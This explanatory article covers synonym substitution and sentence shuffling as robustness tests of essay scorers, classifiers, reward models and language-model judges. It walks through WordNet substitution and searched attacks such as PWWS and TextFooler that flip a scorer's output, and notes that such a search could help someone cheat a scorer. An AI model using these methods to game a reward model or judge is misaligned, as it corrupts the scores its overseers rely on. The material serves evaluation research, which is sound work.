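# Synonym Substitution and Sentence Shuffling as Tests of Text Scoring Models

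## What are these tests, and what are they meant to show?

Synonym substitution and sentence shuffling are two simple ways to test a computer model that scores text. In synonym substitution, the tester swaps some words for synonyms, often from WordNet, a database that groups English words by shared sense. In sentence shuffling, the tester puts the sentences in a random order without changing them. The tester then compares the model's scores for the original and edited texts to find out whether the model responds to what a text says or only to its surface form, meaning its particular words, their order, and its length and layout.

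*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "Tom was a happy man. He lived a simple life." The paper replaces one word in each sentence with a WordNet synonym to get "Tom was a grinning man. He lived a bare life." Shuffling the original sentences gives "He lived a simple life. Tom was a happy man."

Which of the three texts should get the same score depends on what the score is for. A program that sorts texts by topic should treat them all alike. A teacher grading English would probably take marks off for "grinning man", and might also object to a "he" that comes before Tom is mentioned. Someone who only wants the facts could accept the shuffled version but not the synonym version, because a happy man isn't always grinning and a simple life isn't always bare.

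### Scoring models

A scoring model f takes a text r and returns f(r), a number or a label. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) use a similar term more narrowly, for models that rank search results and models that rate chatbot answers. They point out that failures are easy to define for these models, because an irrelevant passage should never outscore a relevant one. Much the same approach works for other scoring models.

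An essay scorer returns a grade, while a classifier returns a label from a fixed list. According to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the first essay scorer, Project Essay Grade, dates from 1966 and used linear regression to predict human grades from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. In an example of classification from *ShufText* (2021), a banking program has to recognise a customer's question about their balance as a balance request.

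A reward model gives a language model's answer a numerical score for quality. Developers train it on human preferences between answers, then use its scores to train the language model further or to pick the best of several answers. A language-model judge is a large language model instructed to grade a text or to choose between two. It might rate a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10, or pass or fail it.

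If r′ is the edited text, both tests come down to comparing f(r) with f(r′).

### What agreement with human scores leaves open

Developers usually defend a scoring model by its agreement with people. They hold back some texts that humans have scored, run the model on them and compare. For essays the standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It adds up the disagreements between model and human, weighting each by the square of the distance between the two scores, and divides that sum by what one would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives the kappa:

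κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays with human score i and model score j, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and K is the number of score levels. An error of three points counts nine times as much as an error of one. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. A common requirement for operational use is a kappa of 0.70. Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of large language models as essay scorers and found kappas from 0.00 to 0.97.

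A high kappa shows that a model's scores resemble human ones. It leaves open what in the text produced them, because a good many surface features go along with quality. Length is the plainest case. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, took 1,000 essays by American school students from a public collection called ASAP 2.0, and found a correlation of 0.73 between human scores and essay length. They then built a scorer that used nothing but the length, with 100 human-scored essays to set the cut-offs between grades. On the remaining essays it reached a kappa of 0.688. The best of the 18 open-weight language models they prompted with the official rubric got 0.604, and calibrating that model on 100 essays in the same way did not help. (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did reach 0.748, on a subset of 50 essays. Two human raters reach 0.745 on this collection.)

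A scorer that looks only at length is nearly good enough to use by the usual standard, but it would give an essay the same grade if its sentences were shuffled or every noun were replaced with another.

Researchers disagree about what the link between essay length and score means. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar correlation for human scores on ASAP 2.0 (0.71), and takes a language model's weaker correlation with length as a sign that it sticks to the rubric. Rangel and Davalos count the same gap as an error, since their models scored long essays too low and short ones too high. Correlations can't settle the disagreement, because longer essays may earn their grades by developing an argument further, or raters may be swayed by length itself, and in an ordinary set of essays length and development go together.

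Vocabulary and keywords raise the same problem. The word "balance" strongly indicates what a bank customer wants, whatever the rest of the sentence says. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that held-out texts often carry the same biases as the training data. Testing on them therefore doesn't protect against the problem, because a cue that worked in training still works in the test.

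Preference data for judges and reward models have this weakness too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that predictors that read only surface form, given the same inputs as a judge, reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections. In one of them, RewardBench, the curators had tried to control for length by keeping the preferred answer no longer than the rejected one. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer was right on 59.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

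Averages also hide what happens to single texts. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that a judge can agree well with people overall and still change its verdict on individual items when someone rewords the question.

### Invariance tests and sensitivity tests

These tests make one controlled change to a text, called a perturbation, and measure how the score changes. Much of the field's vocabulary for them comes from CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues adapted from software engineering. CheckList's perturbation tests need no human labels, because the tester only has to know how the two scores should relate, not the right score for either text.

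In an invariance test, the edit should not change the score. One of their examples takes a tweet addressed to an airline and changes the place name, which should not affect how positive the tweet is. Google's commercial sentiment service failed this test in 20.8% of cases. Another of their invariance tests replaces words with synonyms in pairs of questions, and the model has to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing.

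CheckList's "directional expectation" test uses an edit with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make it more positive, but when negative sentences like this were added, the Google service's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. The test is fairly lenient, because a model that gave every tweet the same score would pass. A sensitivity test in the stricter sense requires the score to change, usually in a stated direction. If the edit damages the text, f(r′) should be lower than f(r).

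A tester needs both kinds of test. Chen and colleagues compare a model that passes only invariance tests to a thermometer stuck at one reading. Their experiment suggests that this problem occurs in practice. They had seven language-model judges check scientific claims against evidence, then edited the claims. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At settings where the judges kept the same verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

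Whoever runs these tests also has to decide how large a change in score counts. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, a toolkit for auditing judges, describe a trial on a 1–10 scale in which a score that changed by one point still counted as "unchanged", while a judge that lowered its score by any amount counted as having noticed damage. A one-point drop would therefore pass either test.

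A scoring model is oversensitive if its score changes when nothing that should count has changed, and overstable if its score stays the same when something that should count has changed. The contrast goes back to Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They observed that image classifiers were oversensitive, since invisible noise could change the answer. The reading systems they studied were overstable, and would treat a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 much like one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881.

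One model can be both oversensitive and overstable. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, could shift an essay scorer's output by 50% by adding three words to a 350-word essay. They could also delete 40% of an essay's words and move another score by less than 1%. They describe oversensitivity as a large response to a small change, and overstability as a small response to a large one. That works for their extreme cases but is risky as a definition. Inserting "not" can reverse a review's verdict and a complete rewrite can preserve it, so the size of an edit doesn't determine how much the score should change.

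### The construct

These tests assume that somebody knows which changes should affect a score. In educational testing, the quality a score is supposed to measure, such as writing ability or knowledge of biology, is called its construct. Chen and colleagues use this idea to define an edit as construct-preserving if the correct verdict, under the criterion in use, is the same before and after. The same edit can therefore preserve the construct under one criterion but not under another. For example, making a text more formal shouldn't affect its score for accuracy, but it should affect its score for tone.

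In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) examine their scorer for short answers in a situational judgment test, which presents students with a workplace-style problem and assesses skills such as teamwork. One student's answer, about two friends quarrelling over a group project, read at roughly a twelfth-grade level. Walsh and Ivan had a language model rewrite it in the short words and sentences of a second- or third-grader. Both versions scored 4.6 out of 5. Equal scores are the right result for a test of teamwork, which isn't meant to measure vocabulary or sentence structure, but in a test of English writing they would be a clear case of overstability.

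Length poses the same problem for test designers, who can reasonably treat it differently under different rubrics. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes changes in length among the edits that should not change a judge's score. In the trial that Hassell and colleagues describe, the planning software left such edits out of the invariance tests because the rubric rewarded depth, so a longer answer might deserve a higher score.

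Researchers mean different things by phrases like "semantics-preserving". *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts an edit to a test question as semantics-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) requires the edited text to keep its truth-conditional meaning, so it must be true in the same circumstances as before. An edit could satisfy both definitions and still turn decent prose into bad prose, which is a serious problem when the text is an essay to be graded, though not when it is a quiz question.

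Rewording a text has been used both in tests where the result should stay the same and in tests where the score should fall. *reWordBench* (2025), a test set for reward models, includes paraphrases that are meant to preserve the meaning completely, so the reward model's preference between two answers should not change. Kabra and colleagues replace words with WordNet synonyms and expect the essay grade to fall, on the grounds that the new words fit badly. They also expect it to fall when sentences are shuffled, because the ideas no longer connect. A scorer that did not respond to the edits would count as robust in a test like *reWordBench* but as overstable in Kabra and colleagues' tests.

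The table gives the expected response for four constructs. "Doubtful" marks cells where the expectation holds for some texts but not others, so someone has to check the edited texts before interpreting the score.

| What the score measures | After synonym substitution | After sentence shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | No change | No change |
| Factual content | No change (doubtful) | No change (doubtful) |
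| Sentiment | No change (doubtful) | No change (doubtful) |
| Writing quality | Lower (doubtful) | Lower |

Topic labels are the easy case. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), a paper on Bengali text, argues that topic and sentiment labels depend on the overall meaning, so they stay correct after edits that make labels attached to particular words wrong. This seems right for topic, at least with ordinary synonyms.

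The assumption that these edits leave the correct answer unchanged is less safe for sentiment. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people labelled the sentiment of sentences before and after synonym substitution, using synonyms from a source other than WordNet. The label stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences and 71% of variants that a search procedure had identified as vulnerable. All of these came from successful attacks on a model, so they are not a random sample, but an "invariance" test in which 15% to 29% of the edits change the human answer will count many justified changes in the model's output as errors. Sentence order can also matter for sentiment. "I hated it. Then I tried it again. I loved it." is a favourable review, but reversing the order of the sentences makes it unfavourable.

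Synonym substitution preserves factual content only if each replacement means the same thing in context. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested several kinds of edit on student answers and found that synonym substitution reduced the grader's reliability the most, partly because some substitutions changed the meaning or broke the grammar. In those cases a lower mark may have been correct. Shuffling keeps every statement but can change what a reader infers from the order. "She took the pills. She fell ill." suggests that the pills made her ill, while the reverse order suggests that she took them as treatment.

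In the writing-quality row, the expected drop after synonym substitution depends on words being replaced carelessly. A well-chosen synonym might leave an essay just as good or improve it.

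## How does WordNet synonym substitution work?

The Princeton University psychologist George Miller and his colleagues began building WordNet in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one sense. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of "board", which belongs to one synset with "plank" and to another with "committee".

Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, defines a word as a pair (f, s), where f is a form, such as a string of letters, and s is a sense. A form with several senses is polysemous, and two words are synonyms if they share at least one sense. Under this weak condition, "recommend" and "urge" are synonyms because both can mean pushing for something, even though only "recommend" can mean praising it.

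Miller and colleagues also give a stricter definition, in which two expressions are synonyms in a given context if swapping one for the other there doesn't change whether the sentence is true. For example, "plank" can usually replace "board" in a sentence about carpentry, but not in one about a company's board of directors. WordNet doesn't record these contexts, so a shared synset means only that two words can replace each other in some context.

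WordNet has separate entries for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and none for function words such as "the" or "of". Version 3.0 contains 117,659 synsets, according to the statistics page in its documentation, *wnstats* (2006). Nearly half of its verbs (5,252 out of 11,529) have more than one sense, compared with about one noun in seven, which makes verbs riskier to replace.

The verb "recommend" has three senses in HyperDic, an online dictionary that displays WordNet's entries. The last column of the table applies each sense to the sentence "Anna highly recommended the film."

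| Definition | Synset | Edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Push for something | recommend, urge, advocate | "Anna highly urged the film." |
| Express a good opinion of | recommend, commend | "Anna highly commended the film." |
| Make attractive or acceptable | recommend | No synonym available |

Princeton no longer develops WordNet, but volunteers maintain a successor, Open English Wordnet (2024). The first of these synsets still has the same three members in that version.

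WordNet lacks some information that would be useful to a tester. It has little about register, so the entry doesn't show that "commend" is more formal than "recommend". It doesn't record which words usually go together, as "highly" does with "recommend" but not with "urge". It also has few specialist terms.

WordNet orders a word's senses by how often each one occurred in a collection of texts tagged for word sense. WordNet's *cntlist* documentation states that Princeton last updated those texts in 2001, and warns users not to treat the order as an accurate guide to frequency. A count over a whole collection also can't show which sense a word has in a particular sentence.

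Of the 95,600 forms in the 1993 version of WordNet, 44,100 were multiword terms such as "car pool". Programs that look up one word at a time never find them.

### The procedure

A careful program goes through nine steps, and most of the bad substitutions in published examples come from leaving one out.

1. Split the text into words and punctuation marks, which programmers call tokenising. A program that simply cuts at the spaces will look up "film." with the full stop attached and find nothing. If it doesn't check for multiword terms, it will treat "car pool" as a car and a pool.

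2. Set aside the words that must not change. These are stop words (very common words such as "the"), names, and any technical terms that the score depends on. In the example this leaves "highly", "recommended" and "film". Many programs protect only the stop words. TextAttack, a software library for attacking text models, includes a WordNet attack whose only restrictions are that it can't replace stop words or replace the same word twice. On a biology answer, it could remove the very term that earned the mark.

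3. Tag each remaining word with its part of speech. "Film" is a noun here, but in other sentences it is a verb. Miller's example is "leaves", which leads to "leaf" as a noun and "leave" as a verb. A program without this step may offer synonyms for both.

4. Reduce each word to its base form, so that "recommended" becomes "recommend". WordNet's own software does this, and returns the entry for "go" when someone types "went". Code that searches the database directly may find no entry for "recommended" and skip it, in which case the test will mostly affect singular nouns and present-tense verbs.

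5. Look up the synsets for that base form and part of speech. For "recommend" there are the three in the table. The commonest shortcut is to pour all of them into one list of synonyms, which makes the next step impossible.

6. Choose the sense that fits the sentence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, always use the most frequent synset. That rule is simple and repeatable, but if "most frequent" means the first in WordNet's order, it gives "Anna highly urged the film." A disambiguation program, which uses the surrounding words to guess the sense, can do better. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, criticise attacks that skip this step altogether, and found that most of the replacements made by one of them came from the wrong sense.

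7. Choose a synonym from that synset, leaving out the original word. Here the only candidate is "commend". Chen, Liu and colleagues also discard rare words and multiword candidates. If nothing is left, the program should move on to another word, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. Few programs check whether the synonym takes the same grammar. Miller and colleagues warned that some verbs with very similar meanings can't replace each other grammatically. "Say" and "tell" share a synset, but "Say me the answer" is not English.

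8. Restore the inflection, turning "commend" into "commended", and correct "a" or "an" if the new word needs it. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, used random WordNet synonyms to create extra training texts, and turned "traumatised refugees" into "shock refugees". "Shocked refugees" would at least have been grammatical, though it is a good deal weaker.

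9. Repeat until the program has replaced a set share of the words, then stop. Reports of tests often give this share without explaining whether it refers to all the words or only to those that the program was allowed to replace.

The result, "Anna highly commended the film," is grammatical and close to the original, but stiffer. No step in the procedure prevents this stiffness, which a grader of writing style might reasonably notice.

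Many testers use a ready-made library instead of making these decisions themselves, so the library's implementation determines each step. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, for instance, produced its synonym edits with a library called nlpaug.

### Replacement rates in recent studies

Researchers still regularly use WordNet for synonym substitution, but the share of words they replace varies widely. Zhang and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% and 20% of the words in film reviews, news items and short snippets of opinion to study whether explanations of a classifier's decisions stay stable. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026) went up to 100% to test whether a hidden statistical watermark in machine-written text would survive the substitution.

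Zhang and colleagues calculate their percentage from all the words in a text, while Chang and colleagues count only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that have a replacement. In a 200-word text with 90 replaceable words, a rate of 20% means 40 replacements by the first method and 18 by the second.

Low replacement rates can also leave short texts unchanged. Zhang and colleagues set the number of replacements at ⌊s·n⌋, the rate s times the number of words n, rounded down. At 5%, any text of fewer than 20 words gets no replacements, so a model would appear perfectly stable on it. A tester who uses low rates on short answers should therefore count the changes actually made.

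High replacement rates, by contrast, make errors likely. If each replacement had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a text with 20 replacements would have only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of containing no wrong word. A text in which a program has randomly replaced every eligible word probably doesn't keep most of its meaning, although Chang and colleagues describe synonym substitution as largely preserving meaning. Such a text is a poor test of invariance, but it can still be used to test how much damage a statistical mark survives.

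Other studies vary the replacement rate to trace how a model's behaviour changes as the edits accumulate. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) used synonym replacement ratios of 30%, 50% and 100%. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) applied WordNet synonyms at an adjustable strength, alongside typing errors and random words, to 300 Wikipedia passages of at least 128 tokens each. The random words help show how much of an effect comes from changing words at all, regardless of their meaning.

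Chen, Liu and colleagues use WordNet rules that each change a single word, rather than a percentage of the words, in questions that are often only a few words long. They then compare the model's answers across all the variants of a question.

### Random and searched substitution

In random substitution, the program picks words and synonyms without looking at how the scoring model responds. The average change over m such edits, r′₁ to r′ₘ, estimates how stable the score is under ordinary variation in wording:

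average change = (1/m) Σⱼ |f(r′ⱼ) − f(r)|

Searched substitution uses the model's own responses to find the edit that does the most harm. Its target is

worst change = max |f(r′) − f(r)|, over every r′ that the procedure could produce

The worst change is at least as large as the average and usually much larger. Nobody can find it by trying every version, because a text with 20 replaceable words and three synonyms for each has 4²⁰ versions, more than a trillion. Practical methods therefore use shortcuts.

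A well-known method is probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It attacks a classifier that assigns a probability to each label. Let P(y|r) be the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label y for text r.

For each word wᵢ, PWWS tries all the WordNet synonyms in turn and keeps the one that lowers this probability most. If rᵢ* is the text with that one replacement, the drop is

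ΔPᵢ = P(y|r) − P(y|rᵢ*)

PWWS also measures how much the classifier relies on the original word. It replaces the word with a marker for "unknown word", giving a text r̂ᵢ, and calls the resulting drop the word's saliency:

Sᵢ = P(y|r) − P(y|r̂ᵢ)

It then combines the two into a priority score:

Hᵢ = (e^Sᵢ / Σₖ e^Sₖ) · ΔPᵢ

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS replaces words one at a time, in descending order of H, and stops when the classifier's label changes.

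Suppose masking "funny" in a film review lowers the probability of the correct label by 0.40, and replacing it with its most harmful synonym lowers the probability by 0.20. For "movie" the figures are 0.02 and 0.25. Although the synonym for "movie" does slightly more harm, "funny" is replaced first, because its weight is e^0.38, or about 1.46, times as large, and 1.46 × 0.20 is more than 0.25. The weighting is fairly gentle, since saliencies lie between −1 and 1 and no word can have more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another.

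In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed a classifier's label for a review from positive to negative. "Laughable" is usually an insult, so the negative label was partly justified.

In their comparisons, most of the damage came from the choice of synonyms, while PWWS's ordering of the words mainly reduced the number of changes needed. They tested a convolutional neural network, an older type of classifier, whose original accuracy on IMDB film reviews was 86.55%. Picking the most harmful synonym for each word, but going through the words in the order of the text, lowered accuracy to 10.00% and replaced 15.06% of the words. PWWS lowered it to 5.50% and replaced only 3.81%.

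PWWS substitutes names as well as synonyms. For each name in the text, it adds as a candidate another name of the same type that is common in texts with other labels. One place name can therefore replace another, which may change the facts. TextAttack's version of PWWS leaves out this step because it requires the full dataset and the correct labels in advance. Two studies that report results for "PWWS" may therefore have run different attacks.

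An accuracy of 5.50% means that for nearly every review, the classifier either was wrong to begin with or could be made wrong by some combination of substitutions that PWWS found. It doesn't mean that synonym substitutions cause an error about 94% of the time. A random test measures how often a typical combination causes an error, so a model could do very well on one test and terribly on the other.

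Ren and colleagues report a "Random" baseline that left the same classifier with 45.36% accuracy. It kept replacing words with randomly chosen synonyms until the label changed, and replaced 22.01% of the words on average. This gave it many chances to change the label, whereas a random test in the sense used here has only one, because it makes one random edit at a fixed rate and records the result. If each new version of a text had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, 20 versions would give a 64% chance that at least one did.

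Zhang and colleagues fix the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and give every model the same pairs of original and edited texts. A search, by contrast, produces different texts for each model because it targets that model's weaknesses. If model A resists better than model B, that may be partly because the search happened to find worse English for B. A failed search also doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a greedy method like PWWS examines only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

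Random substitution is suited to measuring how much an essay scorer's grade would vary if a student had happened to choose other words, while searched substitution is suited to testing whether a student with access to the scorer could cheat it.

### Other sources of substitutes

Chiang and Lee describe three alternatives to WordNet that other attacks use. One uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts are close together. The program takes a word's nearest neighbours as its substitutes. Ordinary embeddings also place many opposites close together, since words like "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences. Counter-fitted embeddings correct this by moving known antonyms apart and known synonyms closer.

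This method covers words that WordNet lacks, finds inflected forms directly, and lets the tester set a minimum similarity. But it gives each spelling a single list of numbers, which mixes the senses of "recommend" together, and closeness often reflects a shared topic more than a shared meaning. Chiang and Lee found only about one WordNet synonym, in any sense, among the 30 nearest neighbours of a typical word.

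The other two use a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to predict missing words. In mask-infilling, the program hides a word and takes the model's top predictions for the gap. The model uses the whole sentence, so its predictions tend to fit the grammar and the program doesn't need to restore inflections. The predictions may not preserve the meaning, though, since "awful" fits "The food was ___" as well as "delicious" does. In reconstruction, the program leaves the original word visible and takes the model's other predictions for that position. This should keep the candidates closer to the original, and Chiang and Lee found slightly more synonyms among them than with mask-infilling, though still fewer than with the embeddings.

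More recently, testers have told large language models to use synonyms. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote whole test items under instructions to keep the meaning and the specialist terms. Setting the temperature (which controls randomness) to 0 and fixing the seed made the process repeatable. A capable model can choose the right sense of "recommend", give the synonym the right ending and keep "car pool" together in one pass.

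The tester loses control over the edit. The instruction doesn't fix the share of words replaced. The model may also correct the grammar or make the tone more formal while replacing words, so a higher grade may reflect a real improvement in the essay.

Chen, Liu and colleagues prefer WordNet for a different reason. They want to detect ambiguous questions, such as "When did the team win the championship?", by checking whether a model's answers change when the question is reworded. A language model has to interpret the question to reword it, and may make it about one particular team, which removes the ambiguity. WordNet substitution avoids this problem because it replaces words without interpreting the question.

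As a compromise, the language model could choose only among WordNet's candidates for each word. It could then pick "commend" over "urge", while the program would still control which words changed and how many.

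## Do the replacement words keep the meaning?

Most of the words that synonym attacks insert are not synonyms of the original words in the sense used in the text. Chiang and Lee checked this for PWWS, an attack that searches WordNet for the most harmful replacements. They used AG News, a collection of short news items that a classifier sorts into world, sports, business, and science and technology. PWWS changed the classifier's label for 4,140 items by replacing 26,600 words, or between six and seven per item.

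For each of these words, Chiang and Lee used a program to guess the original word's sense in its sentence, then checked whether the new word was a synonym in that sense. Only 20.2% of the new words (5,398) were. Another 75.4% (20,055) were synonyms in a different sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the original word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

The paper prints the first and last successful attacks in the file, to avoid any suspicion of choosing bad cases. All six replacements in these two examples use the wrong sense of the original word. In the first, the headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides", and the article "A" became "amp", because "A" can stand for ampere. In the last, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and a scientist who had analysed a man's blood instead "analyzed his lineage".

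The exact percentages are uncertain because the program that identified the senses is often wrong. It comes from NLTK, a library of language tools, and compares the dictionary definition of each sense with the words in the sentence. It can count a right-sense synonym as a wrong-sense one, or the reverse. The paper's appendix re-sorts the same 26,600 words with a separate group for words that fit none of the types, and puts the right-sense share at 16.2%. For attacks on three other classifiers, the share was between 15.7% and 16.8%.

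These rates also describe words that a search picked because they misled a classifier. A word from the wrong sense is more likely to mislead the classifier than a true synonym, so the search favours bad substitutes. Random substitution should preserve meaning more often, but still not reliably if the program draws from all of a word's senses. Xiang and colleagues' "shock refugees", for example, came from a random draw.

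Chiang and Lee treat every wrong-sense replacement as invalid, which is too strict for testing a topic classifier. The item with "cosmos" and "lineage" is still plainly about a Ukrainian presidential candidate. The peptide item is harder to judge, because "profits" and "yield" are typical words of business news, so changing its label to business would be partly justified.

### Substitutes from embeddings and masked models

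Chiang and Lee also examined alternatives to WordNet. They took the words that TextFooler, an attack based on counter-fitted embeddings, had replaced in AG News and generated 30 candidate replacements for each word by three methods. The table shows the average number of each type among the 30.

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Opposite | Other form of the word | None of these |
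|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

One headline contained the words "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date". The embeddings gave "soldier" and "clandestine" as replacements for "Private", while BERT, with the word hidden, predicted "google" and "baltimore".

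The last column somewhat overstates the problem because it counts every replacement word that WordNet doesn't list as a synonym, and some of these are acceptable. TextFooler changed "cardiovascular problems" to "cardiovascular woes", which is easy to understand. But in the same item, it also changed arthritis to "bursitis" and Singapore to "Malaysia".

TextFooler's final replacements were little better than the candidate lists it chose them from. Of the 49,510 replacements it made when attacking a BERT classifier, 0.8% were synonyms in the right sense, 3.3% were synonyms in another sense, and 90.9% were not synonyms, opposites or other forms of the original word.

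### Why automatic filters miss bad substitutes

PWWS accepts any synonym that WordNet offers, but many other attacks filter their candidates. The usual filter is cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that represent two words or two sentences:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The program rejects an edit if the value falls below a chosen threshold.

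Chiang and Lee tested how well such a threshold separates right-sense synonyms from each type of bad substitute. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. The area combines the two over all possible thresholds. A perfect filter gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

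The filter worked very well against opposites (0.980), as expected, because counter-fitting moves opposites apart. It also worked against random words (0.900 for common ones and 0.919 for rare ones). It scored only 0.627 against synonyms from another sense, and 0.433 against other forms of the same word, which is worse than guessing. A word's other forms tend to be closer to it than its synonyms are, so a stricter threshold will tend to remove "commend" before it removes "recommends".

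Attacks also use a sentence encoder, a model that represents a stretch of text as a single list of numbers, to check how similar the altered text is to the original. They compare either whole sentences or the few words on either side of a replacement. To test this filter, Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per news item, using one type of substitute at a time. Even with random common words as substitutes, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, while the minimum that attacks accept is often about 0.85 or lower. Opposites scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored about as high as those for the right sense.

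This happens because the two texts share most of their words, and few encoders have been trained to tell such texts apart. A much larger encoder did no better. Two encoders fine-tuned on human ratings of sentence similarity were better at separating opposites from synonyms, but at least one still had trouble telling the two kinds of synonym apart.

*Double Perturbation* gives an example of a substitution that changed a review's meaning. The reviewer had written that a film "resembles a bad high school production of grease". BAE, an attack that combines BERT's suggestions with a sentence filter, changed "bad" to "great". The classifier labeled the new version positive, which was reasonable given the wording, but this counted as an error. In the same phrase, a second attack changed "bad" to "naughty" and "grease" to "lubrication".

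The problem is more serious in medicine. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, note that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score. They instead use an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. They keep a reworded question only if it follows from the original and the original follows from it, and a language model and a clinician then check the results. This tests factual content better, provided the entailment model is accurate, but two texts can entail each other and still differ greatly in style.

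Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, had found no errors, and changed verbs to forms that were always ungrammatical. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool found an average of only 0.97 errors. For example, it missed the error in "IBM to hires even more new workers".

A high similarity score is weak evidence that an edit has preserved the meaning. Romanou and colleagues cite an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between original and edited questions to support the edits in Brittlebench, their test of how sensitive language models are to the wording of a question. That average covers typing errors, extra spaces and similar changes but not paraphrases, so it has no bearing on synonyms. Even for typing errors it is not very informative, because a question that has lost one crucial word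 will still closely resemble the original.

Their direct check is much more convincing. They had GPT-5 compare 2,400 pairs of questions, using the four types of edit most likely to do damage, such as typing errors and deleted stop words. It found only five pairs in which the edit had removed or altered something needed for the answer. Splitting up "greater than" could do this, for instance. Three experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. People separately rated the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

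### Human checks

Human judgments are more reliable than similarity scores, but they depend on what people are asked. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues note that earlier studies often asked people how similar two texts were. Two sentences that differ by one word may seem similar even if that word changes the meaning. The researchers therefore asked people how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid edit.

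They applied this to reviews that TextFooler and another embedding-based attack, GeneticAttack, had edited. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. One TextFooler edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People shown a mixture of original and edited sentences told them apart correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

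This paper's abstract reports that 38% of the edits introduced grammatical errors, a figure others often quote. It matches the average of TextFooler's rates on five datasets, which ranged from 20.1% to 61.2%. Some later work, including a paper by Alkaeed and colleagues, instead reports 38% as the share of edits that changed the meaning. Elsewhere in that paper, they credit Morris and colleagues with a rate of 10% to 15%. The 38% counts only errors that LanguageTool detected, so the real share of edits with new errors may be higher.

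Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. They raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9 and between sentences to 0.98, and rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error. The average rating for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, depending on the dataset, and the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Removing only the word threshold brought the success rate back up to 53–87%, while removing only the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points.

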